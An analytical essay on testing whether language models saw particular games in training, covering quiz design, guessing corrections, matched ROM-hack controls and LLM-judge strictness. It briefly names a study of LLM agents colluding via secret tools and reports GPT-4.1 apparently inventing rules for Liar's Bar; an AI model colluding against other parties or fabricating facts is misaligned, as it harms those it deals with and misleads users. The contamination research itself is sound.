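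Researchers can adopt these precautions in a familiarity probe with little extra effort. They can ask the model for its best guess, report refusals separately from wrong answers, repeat each question with reasoning switched on and use every name the game goes by. If the score still stays at zero, poor recall becomes a less likely explanation, though the studies of hidden knowledge show that it can never be ruled out entirely.

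### What a zero supports

A zero on a factual quiz is evidence that the model can retrieve little factual knowledge of the game under that prompt. The six models that scored zero on MicroRTS could not produce five particular numbers when asked directly. This does not show that the game was new to them, and the distinction matters because they played with the game manual in their prompt, which describes the units much as a wiki would. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* shows that a passage of familiar text can bring out facts that a question alone does not. A model that could not say what a light unit costs might still, with the manual in its prompt, recall that building light units early and attacking at once is a good way to win.

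## What a high or perfect score implies

A right answer is often stronger evidence than a wrong one. Suppose 30% of exposed models would answer a question correctly and 5% of unexposed models would guess the answer. One right answer then multiplies the odds of exposure by six (30 ÷ 5), which raises a 50% probability to 86%. Five wrong answers to such questions divide the odds by only 4.6, because exposed models often fail to recall rare facts. But a right answer is strong evidence only if the guess rate is low. If 25% of unexposed models would guess correctly, a right answer raises the probability from 50% to only 55%.

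It therefore matters which questions a model gets right. In the reconstruction of the MicroRTS scores, one model got one of five questions right. With 30% recall and a 5% guess rate on every question, that score raises the probability of exposure from 50% to 64%. If the right answer was the light unit's cost, which a model could perhaps guess a third of the time, the probability falls to 21%. If it was the 250 time units for a base, with a guess rate of 1%, the probability rises to 90%. Cui and colleagues don't report which question it was.

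### Could Claude 3.5 Sonnet have guessed?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all five MicroRTS questions right. The table shows the chance of doing this by guessing, if each guess were independent. The last column accounts for the team having tested eight models, any of which could have guessed all five answers correctly.

| Guess rate per question | One model gets all five | At least one of eight does |
|---|---|---|
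| 5% | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 400,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 3,125 | about 1 in 390 |
| 50% | 1 in 32 | about 1 in 4.5 |

In practice the rate differs from question to question. If the real units resemble the random ones that Sorochan and Guzdial start from, a guesser has a one-in-three chance on the light unit's cost and one in four on the ranged unit's damage. A base has 10 hit points, so one in ten is a reasonable rate for the barracks. The two build times are much harder to guess, and one in twenty for each is probably generous. Multiplying the five rates gives 1 in 48,000.

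That figure could be too low, since guesses are not really independent. A model with a good sense of how designers balance strategy games might get several numbers right together. But the other seven models could have used the same reasoning, and in the reconstruction they got only 1 question right out of 35. If they had guessed right half the time, they would have got about 17. One of them was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a leading model from the same period as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it is hard to see why only one of the two could infer the numbers.

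Guessing is therefore a poor explanation for a perfect score. But five right answers are weak evidence of how much of the game's documentation the model could reproduce. The method that gave a 45% upper bound for a score of zero gives a 95% lower bound of 55% for a perfect score, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have failed on almost half of a longer list of similar questions.

### Where the answers could have come from

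Cui and colleagues suspect that models learned the numbers from the MicroRTS wiki, but the game's public code must also contain them, because it charges players for units and subtracts damage. Papers on the game may repeat them. A model could also have learned the quiz itself or looked up the answers with a search tool.

A few more questions could help to separate these possibilities. The 2023 prompt in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* introduces a list of the game's Java classes, functions and attributes, and someone who had read only a description of the rules would not know those names. An even more specific test could ask about the Penny Pincher, a unit that Sorochan and Guzdial's program invented and that they named. It costs 1 resource and has 3 hit points. The ordinary game has no such unit, so a model that knew both numbers would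 almost certainly have read about their work.

| Possible source | What further tests would show |
|---|---|
| The wiki | The model knows other numbers from the same pages and can continue a passage from them |
| The source code | It can name the classes and attributes that store the numbers |
| Research papers | It knows details that appear only in a particular paper, such as the Penny Pincher's cost |
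| The quiz itself | It does well on the original questions but badly on new ones from the same wiki pages |
| Inference from similar games | It gives equally confident numbers for units that don't exist, and fails where MicroRTS breaks with convention |
| A search tool | The log shows a search, and the score falls when the researcher turns the tool off |

Cui and colleagues ran none of these tests, but the model cannot have learned the quiz from their paper, because they tested the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated 20 June 2024 and published their questions in September 2025. The model is also unlikely to have used a search tool, since they don't mention giving the models one. It is also unlikely that the game manual was included in the quiz prompt by mistake. The manual gives the build time of a base, so the other models would probably have got that question right too if they had seen it.

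That leaves the wiki, the code and the papers, all of which count as exposure. The source affects what else the model may have learned. The code, for example, includes ready-made opponents such as LightRush, so a model trained on it could have learned strategies as well as unit costs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score also affects how to interpret the other models' zeros. If one developer's training data included this material by mid-2024, other developers could have collected it too. Suppose that raises the starting probability of exposure for each of the other models from 50% to 80%. With 30% recall and a 5% guess rate, five misses would then lower that probability to about 46%, compared with 18% when starting from 50%. The perfect score is therefore a reason to doubt that MicroRTS was new to the models that failed the quiz. They may have been trained on the same pages and retained less, especially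 the smaller ones, since recall improves with size.

### Crafter, a game that common sense can explain

The answers to the MicroRTS questions are arbitrary numbers. A high score is much harder to interpret when a sensible person could work out the answers, as in the quiz on the survival game Crafter in *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

Danijar Hafner released Crafter in 2021 as a test of general abilities in AI systems. The player explores a randomly generated world of 64 by 64 squares, seeing only a small area at a time, and tries to unlock 22 achievements while staying alive. Eating cows restores food, drinking water relieves thirst, zombies attack at close range and skeletons shoot arrows. Most other achievements form a chain. The player collects wood by hand, builds a table and makes a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. A stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can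 mine diamonds.

Crafter is in effect a small, flat version of Minecraft, with the same zombies, skeletons and sequence of pickaxes. A model could therefore know a great deal about Crafter from the vast amount of writing about Minecraft, without having read anything about Crafter itself. It could also work out some of the answers with no knowledge of either game, since cows are food and iron is harder than wood in the real world too.

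Tang and colleagues wrote 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter, and GPT-4 got 81% of them right. They told the model that each question would test its "commonsense knowledge", asked for its reasoning before the answer and allowed it to reply that it didn't know. They concluded that language models encode a significant portion of the knowledge about Crafter.

That conclusion was enough for their purpose, because they were about to change Crafter's rules and needed to show only that models had expectations the new rules would contradict, whether those came from Crafter, Minecraft or ordinary life. A familiarity probe has to distinguish between these sources. GPT-4's training data may well have included text about Crafter, since the game's paper and code had been public for years and other researchers had already used the game with language models. But a model trained without any such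 text might also have scored close to 81%.

In a second experiment in the same appendix, the team gave a GPT-4 agent Crafter's rules in its prompt. Its average reward in the ordinary game barely changed, from 7.7 to 7.9. The model may have already known the rules, or it may have had trouble using them. Even if it did know them, the result would not show where it had learned them.

### Correcting a multiple-choice score for guessing

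Testers have a standard correction for lucky guesses. Suppose that each question has *k* options, and that a model knows a share *K* of the answers and picks at random on the rest. Its expected score *s* is then

*s* = *K* + (1 − *K*) ÷ *k*

Rearranging gives the share that it knows:

*K* = (*s* − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*)

The *Mars* appendix doesn't give the number of options per question in the Crafter quiz. With four options, a model that scored 81% would have known (0.81 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 75%, of the answers if it guessed the rest at random. With two options, it would have known 62%.

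When a model may decline to answer, the usual correction for guessing subtracts 1/(*k* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, where *k* is the number of options, and nothing for a refusal. A score of 81% on 72 questions means GPT-4 got 58 right and either missed or declined the other 14. With four options, the corrected score is 74% if all 14 were wrong and 81% if it declined all of them. The paper reports only the overall accuracy, so either is possible.

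Both versions assume that a model without the relevant knowledge picks blindly. On the Crafter quiz it would not, since common sense and Minecraft would rule out many of the wrong options. If *g* is the share of questions that a model could answer without having read about Crafter, then 1/*k* in the formula should be *g*:

| Guess rate *g* | Share of answers that must come from exposure, if the score is 81% |
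|---|---|
| 25% (blind choice among four) | 75% |
| 60% | 53% |
| 75% | 24% |
| 81% | 0% |

Nobody has measured *g* for the Crafter quiz, so its score is compatible with anything from thorough knowledge of the game to none.

### How to measure or lower the guess rate

One way to check a multiple-choice quiz is to hide the questions and show the model only the options. If it still does better than chance, the options contain clues to the answer. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four open models on three well-known benchmarks. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat a baseline that always picks the most frequent answer, by up to 33 percentage points.

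LLaMA-2 got the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag without the questions. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible of four endings to a short description. People wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away. A game quiz can avoid this problem by taking its wrong options from the same source as the right one, for example by using the costs of other units in the game.

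Style was probably not the only clue. Balepur and colleagues also had models guess the missing question from the options and then answer it. They examined 43 of LLaMA-2's successes on school science questions, and in 42% of them the guessed question matched the meaning of the real one. A model that knows a game well could likewise guess questions from the unit names and numbers in the options, so a good score without the questions can partly reflect exposure to the game.

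Hiding the questions also misses the main problem with the Crafter quiz, which is that a model can answer by common sense. A model can't use common sense to pick cows from a list of options unless it knows the question is about hunger. A researcher could instead keep the questions and remove the name of the game, asking what a player of "a survival game" needs in order to mine iron. Common sense and knowledge of Minecraft would help as much as before, but knowledge of Crafter would be harder to apply. The score would give a rough estimate of the guess rate, though it would be too high if the model recognised Crafter from the details.

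Another approach is to screen out guessable questions before the quiz. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MINEEXPLORER*, used a similar screen to choose tasks for agents in Minecraft. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether someone who had never played could work out how to complete each task from common sense alone. Hunting a sheep, smelting iron and trading with a villager passed. Crafting a piston and brewing a healing potion did not, because the recipes have no counterpart in the real world. The team kept the 1,497 of 3,382 tasks that could be solved with common sense, since they wanted to test exploration rather than knowledge of Minecraft.

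A familiarity probe should use questions like the 1,885 tasks that Ju and colleagues discarded, such as the exact recipe for a piston. Their judge is a model that knows Minecraft well, so it may label things obvious that would not be obvious to a newcomer. Giving the quiz to people who have never played the game would be a more direct check, and it would produce a guess rate for each question instead of a yes or no.

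Questions with unexpected answers can bring the guess rate below chance. In Crafter, for example, players get saplings from grass. Common sense suggests they come from trees, and in Minecraft they drop from leaves. The Crafter settings that Tang and colleagues print require four stones for a furnace, but Minecraft requires eight. A model that answers "grass" and "four" probably knows Crafter, since relying on Minecraft would probably lead it to answer "leaves" and "eight".

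Correct answers to such questions can show that a model knows a game, but wrong answers don't show that it doesn't. A model may have read about Crafter and still answer from its much stronger memory of Minecraft, just as Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for Tea in a version of Pokémon that doesn't have it.

Questions about invented items test whether a model makes up answers. A researcher could ask how many hit points a "Lancer" has in MicroRTS, which has no such unit. A model that confidently answers "three" will give plausible numbers whether or not it knows them, so some of its correct answers about real units may be lucky guesses. If it says there is no such unit but gives correct numbers for the real ones, it is much less likely to be guessing. The test must include real units because a cautious model might deny knowledge of everything. The invented name must also be absent from related games,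 or the model may answer about a real unit from one of them.

### Leaked questions and the date of a result

A probe's result applies to a particular version of a model. A full product name may not identify that version, since Anthropic released a second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name in October 2024. Cui and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving dated version names for their OpenAI and Anthropic models.

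The result also may not apply to later models, which could learn from new text about the game, such as the appendix on MicroRTS rules and units in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026).

Leaked questions, by contrast, raise a model's score more than its knowledge. The MicroRTS quiz has been at risk of this since September 2025. Although the paper has no answer key, its excerpt from the game manual answers the first question. The full manual probably lists the other units in the same way. Cui and colleagues' software needs that manual to run, and they have made their code public.

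Balepur and colleagues devised a check for leaked multiple-choice questions. They gave models a question with the right answer in all four positions, or with the options blank or missing, and asked for the letter of the correct option. These prompts contain no clue to the letter, so only a model that had memorised the original item could do better than chance. The models narrowly beat the baseline in only one case, and the team found no strong evidence of memorisation. However, the check would miss a model that had trained on the same questions with the options in a different order.

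The MicroRTS questions have no answer options, but their wording offers another way to check whether a model trained on the quiz. The last question reads "How much damage does the attack of the Ranged in MicroRTS?", which anyone else would be unlikely to write independently. A researcher could show a model the first four questions and ask for the fifth. A model that reproduced it exactly would almost certainly have trained on the quiz. If it did not, it might still have learned the answers from a reworded copy.

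The safest remedy is to write new questions for each round of testing. The MicroRTS wiki has enough facts for several quizzes, and a researcher can keep some questions private while publishing the method and a few examples. Comparing scores on the published and private questions would show whether a leak had inflated the result.

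## What the comparison with a famous game controls for

A model can score zero on a quiz about a niche game for reasons unrelated to that game. It may decline questions about video games, misunderstand the instructions or answer in a form that the marking scheme rejects. Researchers can check for such faults by asking the same kind of questions about a famous game, with the same instructions and marking. Medical laboratories do something similar when they test a sample they know to be positive. If that sample comes back negative, they can't trust the test's other negative results.

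A high score on the comparison game shows that the model can answer at least some questions of this kind. It doesn't show that the questions about the two games are equally hard, that their answers are equally hard to guess or that their wording gives the same amount of help.

Differences in difficulty matter because what a score of zero shows depends on *r*, the share of questions that an exposed model would get right. The score on the famous game can overestimate *r* if that game's questions are easier. In the MicroRTS quiz, the seven models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 77% of the StarCraft II questions right. If exposed models would also get 77% of the MicroRTS questions right, then with a 5% guess rate, five misses would lower the probability of exposure from 50% to less than 0.1%. If they would get only 10% right, which is plausible for numbers from a single wiki, five misses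 would lower it only to 43%.

Even if the questions about the two games were perfectly matched, a model would recall more about the famous one, because far more text exists about it and recall rises with the amount of text. The comparison can show that the model was trained on much less text about the niche game than about the famous one, but not that it was trained on none.

### MicroRTS and StarCraft II as an unmatched pair

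Cui and colleagues' two lists of questions differ in the kinds of facts they cover and in how well known those facts are. The StarCraft II list includes a question about the SCV's hit points, which is probably one of the best-known numbers in the game.

The wording also favours StarCraft II, because its questions give more clues to a model that has read about both games. Every StarCraft II question gives both the full title and the abbreviation SC2. Four of the five name the unit's faction, and the fifth identifies the Medivac as a dropship. The MicroRTS questions give only one name for the game, without the common alternative μRTS, and call two of the units "the Light" and "the Ranged", which are ordinary adjectives.

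The MicroRTS answers are probably easier to guess, because some are likely to be very small numbers, while hit points in StarCraft II can run into the hundreds. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain why the seven models did so much better on StarCraft II, but easier recall could explain part of the gap.

Both games have workers and basic soldiers, so the team could have used more closely matched questions, asking for the cost, hit points and build time of each unit in the same words. Even then, the hit points of the SCV, a StarCraft II worker, would appear in many guides and the MicroRTS worker's in very few places. The StarCraft II scores show that the models understood questions about unit statistics and were willing to answer them, but not what the models would have scored on MicroRTS after reading its wiki.

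### Fan-made Pokémon games as matched controls

Ashok and colleagues built a much better-matched quiz from ROM hacks, which are games that fans make by rewriting the code, maps and story of an official game. *Pokémon Brown* is a hack of *Pokémon Red*, and *Pokémon Prism* is a hack of *Pokémon Crystal*. A developer known as Koolboyman led both hacks. Each keeps the engine, controls and screen format of the official game, and the player still collects badges by beating gym leaders.

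The world is new, however. *Brown* takes place in Rijon, a region whose towns, routes and dungeons do not exist in *Red*, and *Prism* takes place mainly in Naljo, another invented region. The rules also change a little. *Brown* adds a Wood type of Pokémon, so different attacks work well against Pokémon of that type. *Prism* adds Gas and Sound types, and in some areas the player walks around as a Pokémon instead of as its trainer.

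The team wrote 100 short-answer questions about each of the four games. The questions covered facts that a player needs to make progress, such as what triggers an event, who hands over an item, which badge a gym leader awards and how routes connect. The team left out optional content, strategy and lists of where wild Pokémon appear. The reference answers had a median length of three tokens. For example, the team asked which item identifies the ghosts in the Pokémon Tower in *Red* (the Silph Scope) and which professor helps the player early in *Prism* (Professor Ilk).

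The team sent each question in a separate request that contained only the name of the game and the question, so a model could not learn from one question that *Brown* is set in Rijon and use the name to answer another. They turned off web search where they could and otherwise checked the logs to confirm that the model had made no tool calls. They marked the answers by hand as right, partially right or wrong, ignoring differences in wording, and gave credit only for right answers. Only 32 of the 1,600 answers were partially right, so counting them differently would barely change the results.

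| Game | GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Red* (official) | 100% | 97% | 92% | 60% |
| *Brown* (hack of *Red*) | 29% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| *Crystal* (official) | 100% | 93% | 94% | 61% |
| *Prism* (hack of *Crystal*) | 29% | 16% | 15% | 16% |

All four models did far better on the official games than on the hacks, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how unfamiliar the hacks were. With the two games of each kind combined, Gemma 4 31B has the smallest gap, 48.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5 has the largest, 83 points. Both got 12% of the questions about the hacks right, so Gemma's gap is smaller only because it knew less about *Red* and *Crystal*.

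The games are closely but not completely matched, because the team took its questions about *Red*, *Crystal* and *Prism* from walkthroughs but wrote those about *Brown* from its own playthrough and notes. Facts in a walkthrough have been written down at least once, while a playthrough can turn up details that nobody has recorded, so the *Brown* questions are harder to answer from memory but also less like the *Red* questions. Three of the models did slightly worse on *Brown* than on *Prism*, possibly because of this difference or because *Prism* has received wider coverage.

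The sample questions also suggest some difference in difficulty. One *Brown* question is about what happens when the player first enters Gravel Town. The answer is that Professor Tim meets the player and takes them to his laboratory, which has more details to get right than the name of a badge. The team reports which types of question it used but not how many of each it wrote for each game.

### What the Fisher exact test shows

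To check whether the gaps could be due to luck, Ashok and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which compares two groups of right-or-wrong results. GPT-5.6-sol gave 258 right answers to the 400 questions, all 200 on the official games and 58 of 200 on the hacks. Suppose that the type of game made no difference. The 258 right answers would then be scattered at random over the 400 questions, with about 129 in each group. The probability that all 200 official questions would be among them is

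C(200, 58) ÷ C(400, 258) ≈ 3 × 10^−61

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A two-sided test also counts the equally unlikely result in which the model gets all the questions about the hacks right and 58 of the official ones. Doubling the probability gives the team's figure, 6.0 × 10^−61. Even for Gemma, with the smallest gap, the figure is 6.5 × 10^−25.

Luck therefore can't explain the difference, but the test can't identify the cause. It uses only the four counts, and a student who answered 200 easy sums and 200 hard ones could produce the same counts. Even a small quiz can give a statistically significant result. If a model got four of the five StarCraft II questions right and none of the MicroRTS ones, the *p*-value would be 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, however badly matched the questions were.

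To isolate the cause, an experiment has to change the model's exposure and keep the questions the same. Kandpal and colleagues did this by grouping trivia questions by their number of relevant documents, choosing 100 from each group, and retraining a model without the documents relevant to those questions. The retrained model also had 30% fewer training steps, so exposure was not the only difference. Outsiders can't retrain GPT-5.6-sol without its Pokémon guides, so a matched game is the best substitute they have.

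Ashok and colleagues attribute the gap to exposure because the games share terminology, mechanics and types of question. That is a reasonable conclusion for most of the gap. Suppose the questions about the hacks were so hard that a model with as much exposure to *Brown* and *Prism* as to the official games would get only 60% of them right. Claude Opus 5 got 12%, so difficulty would still leave 48 points unexplained. For difficulty to explain the whole gap, a model with that much exposure would have to get 88% of the questions wrong, though they include such questions as which region *Brown* is set in. The gap is evidence of less exposure to the hacks but doesn't rule out some exposure, and the team concludes only that the hacks are "substantially less contaminated" than the official games.

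### Where the remaining right answers came from

The models still answered between 8% and 29% of the questions about each hack correctly. Some of these answers needed no knowledge of the game. For example, one *Prism* question is what the player must collect to light a fireplace, and the answer is firewood.

Knowledge of the official games probably helped too. One question about *Crystal* is which move lets the player cross water. The answer, Surf, is the same in *Red*, and a hack that keeps the official engine is likely to keep the move. Close similarity between two games therefore raises the guess rate.

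The similarity between *Brown* and *Red* can also make recall harder. A model that has read a little about *Brown* may answer from its stronger memory of *Red* and score low despite that reading. This confusion is less likely with MicroRTS and StarCraft II, which have less in common.

The combined scores on the hacks hint at the guess rate. Claude Opus 5 and Gemma both got 12% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 14%, although their scores on the official games ranged from 60.5% to 95%. If the right answers about the hacks had come mainly from memory, Gemma would probably have trailed the other two, since it recalled much less about *Red* and *Crystal*. The similar scores fit better with a guess rate of about 12%. But the models may have differed in how often they declined to answer, and a model that had some knowledge of the hacks but often declined could get the same score as one that had none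 and guessed more often.

GPT-5.6-sol stands out with 58 right answers out of 200, about twice as many as any other model. Applying the correction for guessing with a guess rate of 12% gives

(0.29 − 0.12) ÷ (1 − 0.12) = 0.19

so it would have known about 19% of the answers from exposure. But GPT-5.6-sol may also be better at working out what a Pokémon game is likely to contain, or more willing to guess. If its own guess rate was 29%, none of its right answers need have come from exposure. The design can't distinguish between these explanations, because it includes no measurement of the guess rate.

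Some exposure is quite likely, since *Prism* is not very obscure. Nintendo's lawyers stopped its official release in December 2016, days before the planned date, and several gaming sites then covered a leaked copy. General descriptions of *Prism* mention that *Brown* is set in Rijon and that the player's first Pokémon in *Prism* is Larvitar. Those two facts answer two of the six sample questions the team printed about the hacks. A model could have learned both from one short article without learning anything about how to get through either game.

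Answers to individual questions would be more informative than the totals. If all four models had mostly got the same questions right, and those questions were like the one about firewood, common sense would be the likely source. If GPT-5.6-sol's extra right answers included arbitrary names such as Professor Ilk, exposure would be much more likely, because a model could not work out that name by reasoning.

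### How marking changes the scores

Ashok and colleagues also had a language model mark the answers, as researchers often do to save time. It gave lower scores than the human markers did for every model on every game. For example, it gave GPT-5.6-sol 13% on *Brown*, compared with 29% from the human markers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 67% on *Red*, compared with 92%. The table combines the two official games and the two hacks.

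| Model | Official games, people | Official games, judge | Hacks, people | Hacks, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 90.5% | 29% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 90.5% | 12% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 93% | 69.5% | 14% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.5% | 46% | 12% | 5% |

The main result, a large gap between official games and hacks, holds under either marking method, but how much the models appear to know about the hacks depends on the method. By the judge's marks, three of the four models knew almost nothing about them.

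Partial credit doesn't explain the disagreement. Giving half marks for partially right answers raises the judge's score for GPT-5.6-sol on *Brown* from 13% to 19%, so the judge marked 12 answers as partially right. It therefore accepted 25 answers at least in part, while people marked 29 as fully right. The judge gave no credit to at least four answers that people considered right. The same calculation for Gemini on *Red* gives at least nine such answers.

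Other researchers have found automatic judges similarly strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human markers on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the human markers accepted, and the reverse happened in only 0.9%. For example, the judge would reject an answer that was consistent with the facts but not specific enough. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges that rely only on a reference answer give low scores to correct answers that the reference leaves out. Averaging several judges doesn't help if they all make this mistake.

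A judge's errors affect a comparison in different ways depending on whether they are equally common for both games. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two rates: *q*₁, the share of right answers that it accepts, and *q*₀, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a model's true accuracy is θ, its expected score is

*q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

If both rates are the same for the two games, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1), so the judge's errors can't create a gap where none exists. The figures in *Beyond Case Law* give a *q*₁ of 85% and a *q*₀ of 97%, and a judge with those rates would measure a true gap of 71 points as about 58.

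The Pokémon judge accepted a smaller share of right answers about the hacks than about the official games, which slightly widened GPT-5.6-sol's gap, from 71 points to 74.5. People marked all 200 of the model's answers about the official games as right, and the judge accepted 181 of them, or 90.5%. On the hacks, people accepted 58 answers and the judge accepted 32, so it accepted at most 55% of the answers people marked right. One possible reason is that the judge could use its own knowledge of *Red* and *Crystal* to recognise a right answer in unexpected words, but had only the reference answer to go by for *Brown* and *Prism*.

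*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends estimating the two rates from a sample of answers that people have also marked, then using them to correct the score:

θ = (judge's score + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

A researcher running a familiarity probe needs a separate sample for each game. Correcting the *Brown* scores with rates measured on *Red* would not explain most of GPT-5.6-sol's missing marks.

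Scores based on similarity to the reference answer are even less reliable. Ashok and colleagues calculated BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. Claude Opus 5's answers about *Red*, 97% of which were right, scored 0.421, only slightly above the 0.409 for GPT-5.6-sol's answers about *Brown*, 29% of which were right. A right answer with an added sentence of explanation can resemble the reference less than a wrong answer that is about as long as the reference.

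The human marks are the best available measure, but the team did its own marking and reports no rate of agreement between markers for the quiz. A generous marker might accept an answer about *Brown* that is only roughly right. That would weaken the team's case by making the hacks look more familiar than they were.

### What a well-matched pair needs

Research on mathematics tests shows one way to check that two sets of questions match. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) examined whether models had memorised GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems that matched the originals in number of solution steps and size of answer.

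They then tested whether the new problems matched the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8k came out, could not have memorised it, and they did about equally well on both sets. These checks made drops of up to 8% on the new problems good evidence that some models had partly memorised the old ones.

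Such checks are worthwhile because even a careful match can fail. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) re-examined a new version of ImageNet, a widely used image-recognition test. Models scored 11.7 percentage points lower on the new version, even though its makers had tried to match the quality of the original images. After measuring that quality again and correcting for statistical bias, they could attribute about eight points of the drop to a mismatch in quality, leaving 3.6 unexplained. An error of eight points would hardly matter beside the Pokémon gaps, but it could account for most of a ten-point gap between two games.

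A game quiz can borrow most of these methods. The researcher can use one template to ask the same question about both games, such as which badge the first gym leader awards in *Red* and in *Brown*, and take the answers from the same kind of source. To test whether the paired questions are equally hard when the model has the facts, the researcher can put a guide to each game in the prompt and ask them again. If the model then gets nearly everything right on both games, neither the wording nor the marking is lowering its score on the niche game. This doesn't test how hard the facts are to recall without the guide.

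Models trained before a game's release can help measure the guess rate. qingze used a Chinese translation, released in January 2026, of a fan-made game called *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*. A model whose training ended well before any version of that game became public could answer questions about it only by guessing or using knowledge of other games. Older models are usually weaker, though, so their guess rate may underestimate a newer model's.

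To estimate how much a model would recall of a thinly documented game, researchers need a third game that has little written about it but is known to be in the training data. For an open model with public training data, they can search that data for such a game and count the relevant documents. If the model scores 30% on that game and zero on a matched quiz about the niche game, the zero is much stronger evidence that the niche game is unfamiliar to the model than it would be if the only comparison were a perfect score on *Pokémon Red*.

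## Other tests of exposure: self-description, text matching and corpus search

A familiarity probe can miss what a model knows, because it tests only the facts its questions cover. Some researchers instead ask the model to describe the game in its own words, or they compare its output with the game's script. For the few models with public training data, anyone can also search the data.

### Asking a model to describe the game

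Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, used two games to study whether models would accept secret tools that help two players gang up on the rest. In Liar's Bar, a card game, players lay cards face down, claim that they match the round's target card and challenge each other's claims. In Cleanup, players collect apples from an orchard that stops producing when a nearby river gets too dirty, so somebody has to give up time to clean it. Players can also "zap" a neighbour to freeze it for a while.

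To check whether the models might be drawing on memory, the researchers asked all twelve to describe both games. For Liar's Bar, they asked whether the model knew the game and, if so, for details such as the deck, the challenge rules and the best strategy. For Cleanup, their questions included how many steps a zapped player stays frozen. In both prompts, they told the model to admit uncertainty rather than guess or make up rules.

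The eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, all reported that they knew neither game. The other four run on their developers' or other providers' servers, and their answers varied:

| Model | Liar's Bar | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | A party game from Oink Games with 30 drink cards in five colours | Zapping cleans the river and, in some versions, stuns players |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Does not know it | Players move by compass direction; a zap lasts 25 steps |
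| DeepSeek-R1 | Does not know it | Players turn and step forward; a zap lasts 25 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unsure of the rules; there may be several modes | A zap lasts perhaps 25 to 50 steps |

The denials are weak evidence, partly because the prompt encouraged them. Gemini wrote that it could not describe Liar's Bar "without fabricating information, which I am explicitly instructed not to do". The same instruction could lead a model with a vague memory of a game to deny knowing it. The open-weight models' denials that they knew Cleanup are especially doubtful. The game dates from 2018 and has been part of Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of research environments, since 2021. The prompt also named Melting Pot. Models as large and recent as LLaMA 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B were very likely trained on some text about Cleanup.

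Zeng and Rudzicz asked about only these two games. If the open-weight models had described chess under the same instructions, their denials would be stronger evidence that they had not been exposed to the two games. If 70% of exposed models and 95% of unexposed ones would deny knowing a game when told not to invent anything, a denial would lower a 50% probability of exposure only to 42%. Asking again without that instruction would show how many denials it had caused, but the researcher would have to check whether the extra answers were invented.

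Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that GPT-4.1 made up a game, but a model that had read about another game with the same name would also give the wrong rules. Either way, we can't tell from the answer whether GPT-4.1 had read about the Liar's Bar used in the experiment. The prompt gave only the title. Adding the developer and year would help a model identify the right game, but would also give it more material for a plausible guess. Claude's remark about several modes may reflect real knowledge, since the commercial video game Liar's Bar has both a card mode and a dice mode.

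The Cleanup answers didn't match the experiment because all four models described the original game, which shows players an image made of pixels, while Zeng and Rudzicz had rebuilt it in text and changed some rules. A zap lasts five steps in their version, so they marked 25 as wrong, though it could be right for some version of the original. The adaptation didn't exist when the models were trained, so the mismatch shows only that they didn't know the new details. The text version keeps the original's central problem, that everyone needs a clean river but nobody gains directly from cleaning it. A model that had read about Cleanup would know this before its first move.

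Asking a model to describe a game in its own words can reveal knowledge that a quiz on numbers would miss, such as the early attack with light units in MicroRTS. But someone who knows the game has to judge each description and decide how much of it the model could have worked out from the game's title.

### Comparing a model's text with the original

If a game has a written script, a researcher can ask a model to reproduce part of it. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of six video games, did this for *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom drama in which the player, a defence lawyer, finds contradictions in testimony. Fans have published transcripts of the whole game. The researchers asked eleven models to write out the evidence list and the cross-examinations from the first two cases, then measured how closely the results matched the real text.

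They used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| |**b**|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and unrelated texts usually score much lower. The real scripts of the two cases have a similarity of 0.599, because both are about trials in the same game. A model would therefore have to score well above 0.6 to show knowledge of a particular case. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

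| Model | Similarity, first case | Similarity, second case | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.863 | 0.904 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.867 | 0.867 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.816 | 6 |
| o1 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 26 |
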